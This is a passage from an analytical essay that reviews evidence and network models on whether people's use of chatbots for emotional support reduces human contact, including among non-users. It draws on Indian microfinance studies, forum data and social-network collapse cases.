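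The Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect after one and two weeks (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which could lead to complementary use. But the questions were about whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. People would also say yes if Replika had left them feeling lonely or if they wanted to talk to Replika again.

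This null result does not contradict the result of the deactivation trial. Only 155 people finished the trial that found no effect, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between the groups, but probably not one of 0.10 or 0.18. Its scales also measured how people felt about their social lives, not how much time they spent with others. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues also found no measurable effect on social contact in their longer trials of preference, but they mainly compared different versions of a chatbot.

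Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025) with 149 participants. One group talked to a chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day, and the other used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but also came to like spending time with other people more.

The most direct evidence of complementary use comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026), which the Association for Psychological Science describes. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half used AI to prepare for it and half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If Mira rehearses with a chatbot how to tell Jonas that a remark of his hurt her, she may make a call she would otherwise have avoided. But the researchers assigned participants the task of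 preparing, and at home Mira might only complain about Jonas to the chatbot and feel that she had dealt with the matter.

Surveys of young people suggest that those who seek help from AI also seek it elsewhere. Wong (2026) reports in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* that 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 have used chatbots for mental health support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that a fifth of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had used them for mental health advice. The odds of doing so were 1.89 times as high among those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months.

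Distress may also lead people to talk more with friends and family, because they have more to talk about. A student having a bad term might talk to her friends about it eight times, instead of the ten times she would have without a chatbot, while a contented classmate who doesn't use one talks to friends three times. A survey of such students would show that chatbot users confide in friends more than other students do, even though the chatbot had replaced two of her conversations. Selection can therefore hide displacement as well as make it appear where there is none.

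### The Internet paradox

A similar debate took place about the early Internet. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Those who used the Internet more came to talk less with their families, had smaller social circles, and grew lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the Internet mainly to communicate. The effects were small (the average local circle shrank from 24 people to 23), but the finding made the front page of the *New York Times*.

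Most of these effects later disappeared. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, reports on 208 members of the original families two to three years after they went online. Heavier Internet use was still associated with more stress, but no longer with smaller social circles or less talk within the family. It was associated with increases in depressive symptoms in the first period and decreases in the second.

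The same research group then followed 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year, those who used the Internet more gained larger social circles, more trust in others and slightly more face-to-face contact with friends and family. But among those who used the Internet more, extraverts became less lonely and introverts became lonelier, a pattern Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues call "rich get richer" in *Internet Paradox Revisited*. If the same is true of chatbots, an average effect near zero could hide a loss for people who already have few ties.

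Kiesler and colleagues think changes in the Internet explain the reversal better than differences between the two samples do. The number of Americans with Internet access at home more than quadrupled from 1995 to 1998, so users could reach many more of their friends and relatives online. This explanation does not carry over to chatbots. If Jonas starts using a chatbot, Mira doesn't gain a new way to reach him, as she would if he got email, and she may hear from him less.

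Among the Pittsburgh families, the harm faded with experience. Other explanations for this might also apply to AI, since people learn what a new technology is good for, but the deactivation trial does not support that. The people who had used ChatGPT longest had the largest drop in loneliness when they stopped.

The follow-up research also showed how hard it is to keep a control group offline. Kiesler and colleagues offered free Internet access to half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of the households given money had got access on their own, compared with 94% of those offered it free, so the researchers had to abandon the comparison. A year-long trial that tried to keep people away from chatbots would probably face the same problem. A two-week trial that takes AI away from existing users avoids the problem but can't show longer-term effects.

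### A range for displacement

People were speaking less before chatbots became popular. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026) pooled 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, or 28% in all. Some of those words probably moved into text messages. A study that attributed the whole difference in contact between 2019 and 2026 to AI would be counting a decline that began much earlier as an effect of AI.

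The studies suggest that daily AI use reduces contact with people by between zero and about 0.2 standard deviations. The deactivation trial and the Character.AI panel both gave estimates near the top of this range, but these may be too high, the panel's because of selection and the trial's because of several weaknesses. The trials that gave people a chatbot suggest a figure nearer zero, but they were too short, too small or too limited in their comparisons to rule out a loss of 0.1. A loss of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable working estimate. People who use AI to prepare for conversations could gain a little contact.

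Simulating this loss requires expressing it as a percentage of a person's contact, which depends on how much contact varies between people. If the standard deviation of contact is between 50% and 100% of the average, a loss of 0.1 standard deviations means 5% to 10% less contact, and a loss of 0.2 means 10% to 20% less. If a quarter of adults used AI this much, the working estimate would imply an average loss of about 1% to 2.5% across the population, similar to one year of the earlier decline in spoken words.

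Most of that loss could come from practical questions, so these figures cannot be used as estimates of the diversion share p. They may also be too low for a society in which most people use AI. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from individuals whose friends could still use it, and a trial that took it away from whole groups might find that contact recovers more. The range also excludes people who spend hours a day with an AI companion. The best evidence about them is the Character.AI panel, in which the heaviest users were the least likely to return.

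## Whether people who do not use AI lose support too

The suspected loop requires chatbot use to affect people other than the user. Mira's use of a chatbot has to reduce the support Jonas gets, and that loss has to change what he does next. If chatbots affected only their users, the total loss to a society would be the loss per user multiplied by the number of users. Estimates so far suggest that total would be small, and people who avoided chatbots would be unaffected.

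No study has tracked whether people who do not use AI lose support when the friends they confide in start using it. The best evidence concerns other kinds of help, especially small loans in India, where researchers recorded who lost ties when the loans became available.

### Why trials of scattered individuals miss spillover

The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks, like almost every other trial of chatbots, recruited participants who did not know one another. This works well for measuring how AI affects its users, but the researchers did not question the participants' friends. Those friends also went on using AI whichever group the participant was in, so any effect of their AI use on participants would be about equal in both groups and would cancel out when researchers compared them.

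Suppose that without chatbots everyone would spend 10 hours a week with friends. Using a chatbot reduces the user's time with friends by half an hour. Everyone, user or not, also loses 2 hours multiplied by the share of their friends who use one, because those friends call and come out less. If a quarter of the population uses chatbots, non-users spend 10 − 2 × 0.25 = 9.5 hours with friends and users spend 9. A perfect trial would measure the half-hour difference between them, which averages to a loss of 0.125 hours per person across the population. The true average loss is 0.625 hours, five times as much, and 60% of it falls on people who don't use chatbots.

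The same trial could also make AI look worse for society than it is, if chatbots left their users calmer and better company and their friends benefited. To measure either kind of spillover, researchers have to compare whole communities that differ in how many of their members use chatbots.

### Loans in 75 Indian villages

In many poor villages, people borrow from friends and neighbours without a contract and are expected to lend in return. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to these ties when an outside lender moves in. In 2006 a microfinance company, which makes small loans to poor households, planned to open in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. It had entered 43 of them by the end of 2010, before a credit crisis in a neighbouring state stopped its expansion.

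The researchers mapped the ties in all 75 villages before any loans arrived and again in 2012. They asked adults whom they visited, prayed with, borrowed from, lent to and went to for advice, among other things. Two households counted as tied if someone in one had any of these dealings with someone in the other.

Networks shrank more in the villages with loans. In villages without loans, about 11% of all possible pairs of households had a tie, and the loans lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly a ninth. A gap this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100 if loans made no difference, so this figure is only suggestive by itself.

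Only 18.5% of households took out a loan. If only borrowers' ties had suffered, nearly half of those ties would have had to disappear, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible. To find out which households lost ties, they predicted how likely each household was to borrow if loans were available. Households without a woman aged 18 to 57 were ineligible, for example, and those far from the local leaders whom the lender told first were less likely to hear about the loans. Because the prediction covered all 75 villages, the researchers could compare unlikely borrowers in villages where loans arrived with similar households in villages where they did not.

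| Pair of households | Effect of loans on the survival of an old tie | Effect of loans on the formation of a new tie |
|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely to borrow | −5.8 points | −2.3 points |
| One likely, one unlikely | −4.9 points | −1.6 points |
| Both likely to borrow | −1.9 points (could be chance) | −1.4 points (could be chance) |

Households with no interest in the loans therefore lost ties to each other at least as often as anyone else. Without loans, 48% of the old ties between two unlikely borrowers survived the six years, and the loans lowered that by 5.8 points, or about an eighth. The share of unconnected pairs that formed a tie fell proportionally more, by almost a third from 7.5%. Pairs without a tie also outnumbered tied pairs by about fifteen to one, so most of the missing ties were probably ones that never formed. A study of a university's email during the campus closure reached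 a similar conclusion about weak ties.

Among households unlikely to borrow, ties for advice were 5.0 percentage points less likely to survive when loans were available, almost the same as the 5.2-point drop for borrowing and lending ties, although the company offered no advice. Among groups of three households that were all unlikely to borrow, 25% stayed fully connected without loans, and the share was 7.8 percentage points lower with loans. A mutual friend taking out a loan therefore cannot fully explain the losses.

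The company, not the researchers, chose which villages to enter first, so villages with and without loans may have differed in other ways. The prediction method also classified 54% of households as likely borrowers in villages without loans, but only about a third in villages with loans. A simpler prediction method did not have this imbalance and gave similar results.

### The randomised trial in Hyderabad

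Banerjee and colleagues then tested the same hypotheses in the city of Hyderabad, where another lender had entered a random half of 104 neighbourhoods in 2006 and the other half in 2008. The crisis stopped all its lending in 2010. In 2012 the researchers surveyed 5,744 households, comparing neighbourhoods that had received about four years of lending with those that had received about a year and a half.

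The researchers could not afford to map every tie, so they asked people how many households they knew with particular traits, such as five or more children, and estimated the networks from the answers. Neighbourhoods with longer exposure had about a fifth fewer ties, a difference that would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if exposure had no effect. The probability of a tie between two unlikely borrowers was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower, from a base of 2.7%, and the statistical evidence for this difference was stronger.

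The households' own counts of their ties match this pattern less closely. Unlikely borrowers reported about 0.4 fewer ties for borrowing and lending, out of roughly four. They also reported a smaller loss of ties for advice and company, which could be due to chance. Likely borrowers reported slightly more ties for advice and company than their counterparts elsewhere.

The lost ties made it harder for unlikely borrowers to ride out a bad month. When an unlikely borrower's income fell by 100 rupees, the household cut its non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the neighbourhoods that got loans late and by about 13 in those that got them early. Likely borrowers' ability to ride out a bad month did not change measurably. The differences between neighbourhoods remained two years after the lending stopped, which is evidence against support networks recovering as soon as the outside source disappears.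 The people who gave up ChatGPT saw more of others within a fortnight, but they may still have had their friends, whereas some of the Hyderabad ties had probably never formed.

### Why households that never borrowed lost ties

The unlikely borrowers grew apart. Most theories of networks predict the opposite, because some of their neighbours no longer needed to exchange loans with them, which gave them more reason to hold on to one another. Banerjee and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people choose how much to go out but meet others by chance, at the town square or a tea shop. Seeing a friend there keeps the friendship going, and seeing a stranger sometimes starts one.

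In the model, the average number of ties that a member of one group has with another group is

d = m × e × e′,

where m is the number of people in the other group with whom a tie would suit both sides, and e and e′ are how much the two groups go out, on a scale from 0 to 1. When loans arrive, likely borrowers gain less from meeting neighbours and go out less. The tea shop then offers less to everybody else. Unlikely borrowers may have gone there largely in the hope of meeting people who could lend to them, so they may cut back even more than the borrowers do.

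Suppose e starts at 0.8 for both groups and, after the loans arrive, drops to 0.76 for likely borrowers and 0.72 for unlikely borrowers. Ties between two likely borrowers fall by about 10%, since 0.76² is about 90% of 0.8². Ties between two unlikely borrowers fall by 19%, although neither person values the other any less. Advice ties fall too, because people maintain them at the same tea shop.

When one person withdraws, going out becomes less rewarding for everyone else, so the first effect grows through a series of smaller rounds. The total is much like s/(1 − g), where s is the first effect and g is the size of each round relative to the one before. If going out takes enough effort and people also enjoy it for its own sake, social life settles at a single, lower level and there is no tipping point. If people went out only for the social ties, a second outcome would be possible, in which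 nobody goes out.

Banerjee and colleagues built the model after seeing the Karnataka results but before analysing the Hyderabad networks, so the second study tested its predictions. They do not claim it is the only explanation. For instance, borrowers might have contributed less to a shared fund for neighbours in difficulty, though the researchers have no evidence that such a fund existed.

### How far emotional support resembles credit

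Neighbours who lend money and friends who comfort each other both expect help in return, but on no fixed terms. Formal lenders and AI offer the same kinds of help without the obligation to return the favour. People who don't use these sources may still depend on others who do, and one relationship often provides several kinds of help. If Mira and Jonas share worries, lifts to the airport and football, losing one may endanger the others, as the fall in advice ties suggests.

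The model fits places where people meet without arranging it, such as a student common room or an office coffee machine, much better than it fits close friendships. In those places, one person's absence makes a visit less worthwhile for the rest. Close friends mostly choose each other. If Jonas hears less from Mira, he can ring someone else, as people in the phone records did, and two people who both dislike chatbots can seek each other out. When people can search for others to talk to in this way, the unlikely borrowers' puzzle should not arise.

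Microfinance also required weekly repayments, which left some borrowers with less cash to lend to friends. Confiding in a chatbot does not reduce the comfort a person has to give in this way, though it may leave them with less practice and less time. A friend's sympathy, unlike money, means more because it comes from that friend, so a chatbot should replace friends less completely than a lender replaces neighbours.

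Access also differs. A village household that the lender would not serve had nowhere to turn when its neighbours withdrew, whereas Jonas can open a chatbot tonight for free. Doing so would soften his loss, but it would also raise the diversion share and so continue the loop. That could not happen in the villages, because excluded households could not switch to the lender.

Outside institutions can also strengthen networks. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Nepal in which people randomly given savings accounts were less likely to lose existing ties and more likely to form ties with people who had not received one. In Kenya, access to savings accounts increased the money that people gave one another. Savings made people better able to help, whereas loans may have made them less able. By analogy, the effect of chatbots may depend on whether they leave users with more to offer friends or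 only with less need of them.

### Students who ask each other less

Students give the most direct accounts of losing help because other people use AI. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that asking a classmate for help now often involved AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One student who had never used AI said that when she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another said that anyone who admits to struggling will probably hear, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead."

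The helpers lost something too. One student described typing her classmates' questions into ChatGPT and passing on the answers. They were warmly grateful, but she felt she had done nothing to earn their thanks. Blau's experts, by contrast, gave up working time but gained prestige.

The same student said that each of her classes used to have a lively group chat full of homework questions, but that the new chats were almost silent. Another student stopped reading class chats once she began using ChatGPT. As with the tea shop, a student who never uses AI can still post a question but may find few people there to see it. An officer of a student honour society also noticed less contact between beginners and experienced students, who had often met through such questions.

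Most of this help concerned homework, but some students also valued the comfort it gave them. One missed the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment with friends, but said they no longer asked them for help when ChatGPT could solve the problem. Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their community, such as greater isolation.

Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal, and seventeen interviews cannot show how common they are. Only two of the students never used AI. The interviewers also asked directly whether AI had changed how students dealt with one another, which may have led some of them to blame it for a quiet class. One student who thought his classmates had become less social said he still asked friends for their solutions, because he liked seeing their different ways of programming.

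### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Researchers can count the questions on public question-and-answer sites, and the best-known decline in activity was on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, cite estimates that ChatGPT reduced activity there by 14% and 25%. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about a third of the total before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its release.

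These losses also affect people who don't use AI, because a public answer helps strangers who find it years later. Those who still ask may wait longer for a reply. On a sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the site's most experienced members had started to withdraw before chatbots could have been the reason. Their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

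Sites where people socialize more seem to have fared better. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in developer communities on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, and suggested that social bonds had protected them. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, found that students preparing for the SAT, an American college admissions test, did not immediately ask for fewer explanations, and their requests for advice on study strategy began to grow faster.

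Ibrahim and Zaki show how easily researchers can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computers, with 90 hobby communities. They counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release and in the same months a year earlier, then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18%, but these communities had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years.

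### Forums for emotional support

Ibrahim and Zaki also counted posts in 29 communities where people seek comfort or a listener, including forums for grief, loneliness, divorce and suicidal thoughts. These counts come closest to directly measuring public emotional support since chatbots arrived. Posts fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 5%, so on its face the result is no clear change.

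But across the 66 earlier dates, the support communities had grown about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, so after ChatGPT's release they fell roughly 11% short of that trend. The shortfall may mean nothing, because the earlier estimates ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, and about one in six was negative. For this reason, Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusion from comparing support forums with advice forums.

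The comparison also ended too early, in May 2023. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support began to rise steadily only after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A second comparison, of 2024–25 with 2021–22, covers the right period. In that comparison, the support communities gained about 10% relative to the hobby communities, while in the only earlier comparison of the same length they gained about 21%. They were therefore about 9% below the level a 21% gain would have produced, but one earlier comparison isn't enough to show how much such figures vary by chance.

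AI-written posts could hide a further fall in the number written by people. Ibrahim and Zaki used software that scores how closely a text resembles AI writing, and estimate that the share of AI-written posts rose by 3 to 5 percentage points more in the support communities than in the hobby ones. They found no such rise in the replies, although the software often fails to recognise short comments written by newer models.

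An earlier study, Gao and Hahn's *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (2025), did find that posts in communities advising on relationships, careers and health fell by about 8% of their average number. Gao and Hahn compared these communities only with themselves a year earlier, so their estimate includes any long-running trend in posting.

The two sides also expect different communities to decline. If shared experience protects a forum, as Burtch and colleagues suggest, people should keep confiding in fellow widows and recovering drinkers. But if people value a listener who does not judge, the most personal forums should lose people first. The Reddit data don't yet show which prediction is right. They also provide little evidence about Mira and Jonas, because people on these forums mostly confide in strangers. Someone could take fewer worries to friends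 and still take as many as ever to a forum.

### Whether loneliness spreads between friends

Spillover could also occur through mood. In 2009 John Cacioppo, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis reported that loneliness spreads through social networks. They used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in a Massachusetts town for decades and recorded participants' friends and relatives. People were 52% more likely to be lonely if someone directly connected to them was lonely, 25% more likely if a friend's friend was, and 15% more likely if the lonely person was one step further away. The effect was stronger between friends than between relatives. Lonely people also tended to move towards the edge of the network, where they had fewer ties.

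If loneliness spreads between friends, a chatbot user who becomes lonelier could make her friends lonelier too, including those who have never used one. But friends may also be lonely together because lonely people befriend each other, or because an event such as a factory closure made a whole street lonely at once. Cacioppo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by following people over time and accounting for how lonely both friends had been before.

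Critics doubt that this is enough. In 2008 Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied similar methods to American teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends. In 2011 Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed mathematically that observational data generally cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar people to become friends, unless researchers have measured every trait that drives both friendship and the outcome. Tyler VanderWeele calculated how strong this hidden similarity would have to be to explain the Framingham results. He found the results on obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust, but those on happiness and loneliness less so.

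There is therefore good evidence that loneliness clusters, but not that it spreads. Even if loneliness spreads, relief from it might spread too, so whether AI makes non-users more or less lonely would depend on its effect on users. Trials have found both relief after a single conversation and no gain after two weeks.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, build on Christakis's idea that people we have never met influence us through our friends. They argue that as AI companions take up a larger share of people's relationships, less influence will come from other humans. People may then hear less about one another's suffering and feel less moved to help. Social norms may also change more slowly, because people press each other less to reconsider. Knox and colleagues expect such harms to become visible only over long periods and at large scale. That expectation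 is plausible given the Indian results, which researchers could detect only by studying whole villages over years, but the paper does not test any of these hypotheses.

### Relief for people who help too much

Jonas might be glad to get fewer calls. The experts in Blau's office already got more questions than they wanted, and Varadarajan and colleagues found that many people who confide in AI do so to avoid being a burden. If these users are right that they would be a burden, the people they would have turned to have more time and patience for others, including those who do not use AI.

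Suppose Mira's aunt gets 30 requests a month from relatives who want to talk, but she can take only 20 calls. If a fifth of the requests go to AI instead, 24 remain. She still takes 20 calls, and a caller's chance of being heard rises from 67% to 83%. Relatives who would never use a chatbot benefit from those who do, and the aunt has as much contact as before. Jonas hears from four people a month and could easily listen to more. With the same diversion, he would hear from about three, and nobody's chance of being heard would improve, because he was not turning anyone away.

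Listening to other people's troubles can distress the listener. In 1984 the sociologists Ronald Kessler and Jane McLeod found that bad events in the lives of people close to them distressed women more than men, which they linked to women's greater role in caring for others. Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months and reported in 2007 that girls who dwelt on problems with a friend grew closer to that friend but also became more depressed and anxious. Boys who did so grew closer without the added distress. If girls took some of this talk to a chatbot, they might distress each other less, but they could also lose some of the closeness that came with it.

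Knox and colleagues also see a benefit, because AI companions can do emotional work for long periods without tiring, which could save human carers' energy for the situations where it is most valuable. They cite an experiment in which AI assistance helped people giving peer support write more empathetic messages and feel more confident doing so. The student who passed on ChatGPT's answers felt the opposite, perhaps because ChatGPT had done all the work.

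There is little evidence that helpers become more available when fewer people ask for help. On the Ethereum site, people waited longer for an answer after the number of questions fell by 90%. Volunteers who visit a site partly to see new posts have less reason to come when there are few, and the remaining questions may be harder. In a study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, comments in Reddit communities rose by 12% after Google began showing AI answers in its search results, while the number of posts did not detectably change. Posts therefore drew more comments on average, but either extra visitors from Google or helpers with more time could explain this.

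A relative or close friend is less likely than a volunteer on a website to drift away when requests fall, so relieving listeners of some requests may work better in families than it did among programmers. Where it works, it lowers the feedback gain, because people have less reason to turn to AI when their listener is rested. This relief should matter most in families and groups where one or two people do nearly all the listening, and hardly at all between two friends who confide in each other about equally.

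## When individual withdrawals spread through a network

When Mira takes her worries to a chatbot, she calls her friend Jonas less often. If he then withdraws from his other friends, and they withdraw from theirs, her change of habit could affect people she has never met. If he doesn't, the loss ends with him. Economists and physicists have modelled when such withdrawals spread, though mostly for trade and websites.

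### Favours and markets that crowd each other out

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, modelled an economy in which some people trade favours over time with one partner they know well, while the rest buy and sell for money among strangers. The market offers more variety, but buyers have to search for sellers, and the search is shorter when more people use the market.

No court enforces a favour. Someone who refuses one saves the effort, but her partner then ends the relationship and she has to rely on the market. She therefore does the favour only if

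F − c ≥ M(μ),

where F is the present value of the relationship's future, c is the cost of the favour, and M(μ) is what she could get by leaving for the market when a share μ of the population uses it. Suppose F is 12, c is 3 and M is 12μ. With a third of people in the market, leaving is worth 4 and staying is worth 9, so she helps. Once more than three quarters of people are in the market, leaving is worth more than 9 and she refuses. In the full model the relationship thins out before it ends, because partners respond to a growing market by turning down the costliest favours first.

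Kranton then let each new generation choose whichever way of trading had just left people better off. Everyone ends up in the market if it starts above a critical size, and everyone ends up trading favours if it starts below that size. Favours are the better system when one partner can usually supply what the other wants, and the market is better when people's wants are varied and specific. But because the outcome depends on the market's starting size, either system can take over even when the other would have been better for everyone.

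One of Kranton's examples is the !Kung of southern Africa, who used to share meat from large kills and exchange gifts over many years. According to the anthropologist John Yellen, when trade gave them easy access to goods, they began to hoard and moved their hearths inside their huts, where neighbours could not see what they had. Kranton's example of the opposite outcome is Cairo, where people use personal connections to get jobs and subsidised goods. Because so many do, these things are hard to get without connections, so everyone has to cultivate them.

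Like the market, a chatbot gives Mira somewhere else to go, so she has less to lose if she lets Jonas down. But Kranton's tipping point exists because each person who joins the market makes it more useful to the next. A chatbot comforts Mira about equally well whether a million people use it or a billion, though revenue from more users may eventually fund better models. If M does not depend on μ, the end of one friendship has no effect on any other. Friendships would then fail separately as chatbots improved, each at its own threshold, and the population would have no tipping point.

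Exits are also permanent in the model because people can form a partnership only at the start of their lives, but the students in the phone records replaced many of their contacts within months.

### Who leaves first

Withdrawals can spread between friends only if people have several ties and one person's exit changes what the others gain by staying. Gagnon and Goyal (2017) modelled this case in *Networks, Markets, and Inequality*. Their working paper, *Social Structure, Markets and Inequality* (2015), sets out the calculations. Each person chooses whether to exchange with friends and whether to use a market. Exchanging with friends is worth 1 for every friend who also does so, minus a fixed amount. Using the market is worth 1 minus its price, whatever anyone else does.

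Suppose a person gains 1 from each confiding friend and 1 from using a chatbot. Keeping up the habit of confiding in friends takes 1.8 in time and effort, and using the chatbot takes 0.5. Without the chatbot, she needs at least two confiding friends to make the habit worthwhile. If the chatbot is a substitute for friends, so that using both is no better than using one, she needs three, because two friends give a net benefit of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, less than the chatbot's 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it is a complement, so that each friendship is worth twice as much to someone who also uses the chatbot, one friend is enough. Using both gives her 2 + 1 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 from the chatbot alone.

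Whether a person stays also depends on their place in the network. They need enough friends who stay, those friends need enough friends who stay, and so on. When the market is a substitute for the network, people on the edge leave and a well-connected core remains. This may be one reason the least sociable respondents in the American poll were the most likely to have used AI when lonely.

Some withdrawals leave people worse off in total. Suppose the burden of confiding is only 0.8, and a woman at the edge of the network has one friend. Staying is worth 0.2 to her and the chatbot is worth 0.5, so she gains 0.3 by switching. Her friend loses 1, a spillover she has no reason to count. Inequality between the best and worst connected falls, because people at the edge gain a new option and people at the centre lose partners. When the chatbot complements human support, nobody loses, but the well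 connected usually gain most.

Gagnon and Goyal illustrate both cases with existing research. In Mumbai, English-language schooling began to pay better in the 1990s. Working-class boys, who found jobs through caste networks, mostly stayed in Marathi-language schools, while girls, who had few such contacts, moved to English-language ones. In Kerala, mobile phones made fishermen's contacts more useful, and the crews with the best contacts adopted phones most. These examples show that the model can describe real networks, but Gagnon and Goyal chose them after the results were known.

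Gagnon and Goyal also make the optimistic assumption that people always settle on the best stable outcome available to them. They therefore set aside another stable outcome in their model, in which everyone has withdrawn because confiding is worthless when nobody else does it.

### One exit in a group of six

Suppose people stay in a network only while at least k of their contacts stay. Those with fewer than k contacts leave first. If that takes others below k contacts, they leave too, and this continues until nobody else leaves. The people who remain form the network's k-core.

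An example with six friends can show how much the spread of withdrawal depends on the pattern of friendships. Mira, Jonas, Petra, Omar, Lena and Tom each keep confiding only while at least two of their friends do. In the first pattern, they form a ring in that order, with Tom linked back to Mira. In the second, Mira, Jonas and Tom form one triangle and Petra, Omar and Lena form another. In the third, the same triangles are joined by ties between Mira and Petra, Jonas and Omar, and Tom and Lena. In each case, Mira then turns to a chatbot and stops confiding in anyone.

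| Pattern | Ties per person | Next to leave | Then | Then | Still confiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | Jonas, Tom | Petra, Lena | Omar | 0 |
| Two separate triangles | 2 | Jonas, Tom | nobody | – | 3 |
| Two linked triangles | 3 | nobody | – | – | 5 |

When Mira leaves the ring, everyone else eventually leaves too. Omar is the last to go, although he was never close to her and may not know that a chatbot started it. In the separate triangles, each person has as many friends as in the ring, but only three people leave. In the linked triangles, everyone has one more friend than they need to stay, so nobody follows Mira.

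Gagnon and Goyal's two kinds of chatbot change these results by raising or lowering the minimum number of friends a person needs to stay. If a chatbot that replaces friends raises the minimum from two to three, the linked triangles still look healthy, because everyone has exactly three friends. But when Mira leaves, Jonas, Tom and Petra drop to two and leave, and Omar and Lena follow. If the chatbot instead makes friendships more useful and lowers the minimum to one, even the ring survives her exit. The same product could therefore make a group fragile or robust, and nobody would notice the fragility until the first person left.

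In a large network, the feedback gain g corresponds to the average number of friends whom one exit pushes below their minimum. If a person who leaves has ten other friends and one in twenty of them is already at their minimum, g is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and each exit causes about one more in total. If one in eight is at their minimum, g is 1.25, and exits multiply until they reach parts of the network where people have more friends than they need. The value of g probably differs a lot between a close family and a first-year hall of residence, but surveys of AI use do not include the question needed to estimate it: how few confiding friends would make someone stop confiding?

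### The collapse of Friendster and iWiW

Social networking sites have declined in ways that resemble these cascades, and their records show who was linked to whom. Friendster, an early site with 117 million accounts in its final records, lost most of its users from 2009, after interface changes, technical problems and the rise of Facebook. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) assumes that users stay while the benefit they get from their friends outweighs the drawbacks of using the site. When the site gets worse or a rival gets better, users need more friends on the site to stay. Those with too few leave, which can leave their friends with too few as well.

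They simulated the collapse by raising the minimum by six friends a month, from 3 to 67. The number of simulated users who remained closely followed the volume of Google searches for the site (R² = 0.97). This fit is limited evidence because the researchers chose the start and end points to match the data, so it tests only the path between them. They also assumed the steady rise in the minimum without measuring it. Even in their simulation, the cascade stops at each level of the minimum and resumes only because the site keeps getting less worthwhile.

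Their comparison of five sites is more informative. Facebook and LiveJournal, which were thriving, would have lost 80% of their users if people had needed about 10 friends on the site to stay. Friendster and Orkut, which had failed or were declining, would not have lost as many until people needed 60. The failed or declining sites therefore had more resilient networks, although the Facebook and Orkut figures come from partial samples. A site's quality relative to its rivals mattered more than the pattern of ties between its users. If friendships are similar, the quality of AI support and the effort of seeing people could matter more than how people's friends are connected.

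The Hungarian site iWiW gives better evidence that leaving is contagious, because its records include each user's last login. In 2010 it had 3.5 million active users in a country of 10 million. *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations* (2018) notes that Facebook overtook it in daily visits that year, and that users at the edge of the network left before central ones. Török and Kertész (2017), in *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, calculated what share of each person's friends were still active when that person last logged in. Users with fewer than about 130 friends typically left while around 90% of those friends were still active, so most of them probably didn't leave because their friends had. Better-connected users most often left when about 45% of their friends were still active.

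Török and Kertész then simulated the site. In their model, some people leave on their own, at a rate that rises with Facebook's popularity. Others leave about two weeks after the share of their friends still on the site drops below a personal threshold, which averages one half. The model closely reproduced the decline, and it fit better when each person responded to about ten close contacts than when they responded to 200. Without the effect of friends leaving, the simulated decline diverged from the real one in mid-2010.

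Each cascade in the iWiW records died out, and new ones began only because more people left for reasons of their own. Departures eventually became so common that the cascades ran into one another, and Török and Kertész conclude that by then advertising could no longer have saved the site.

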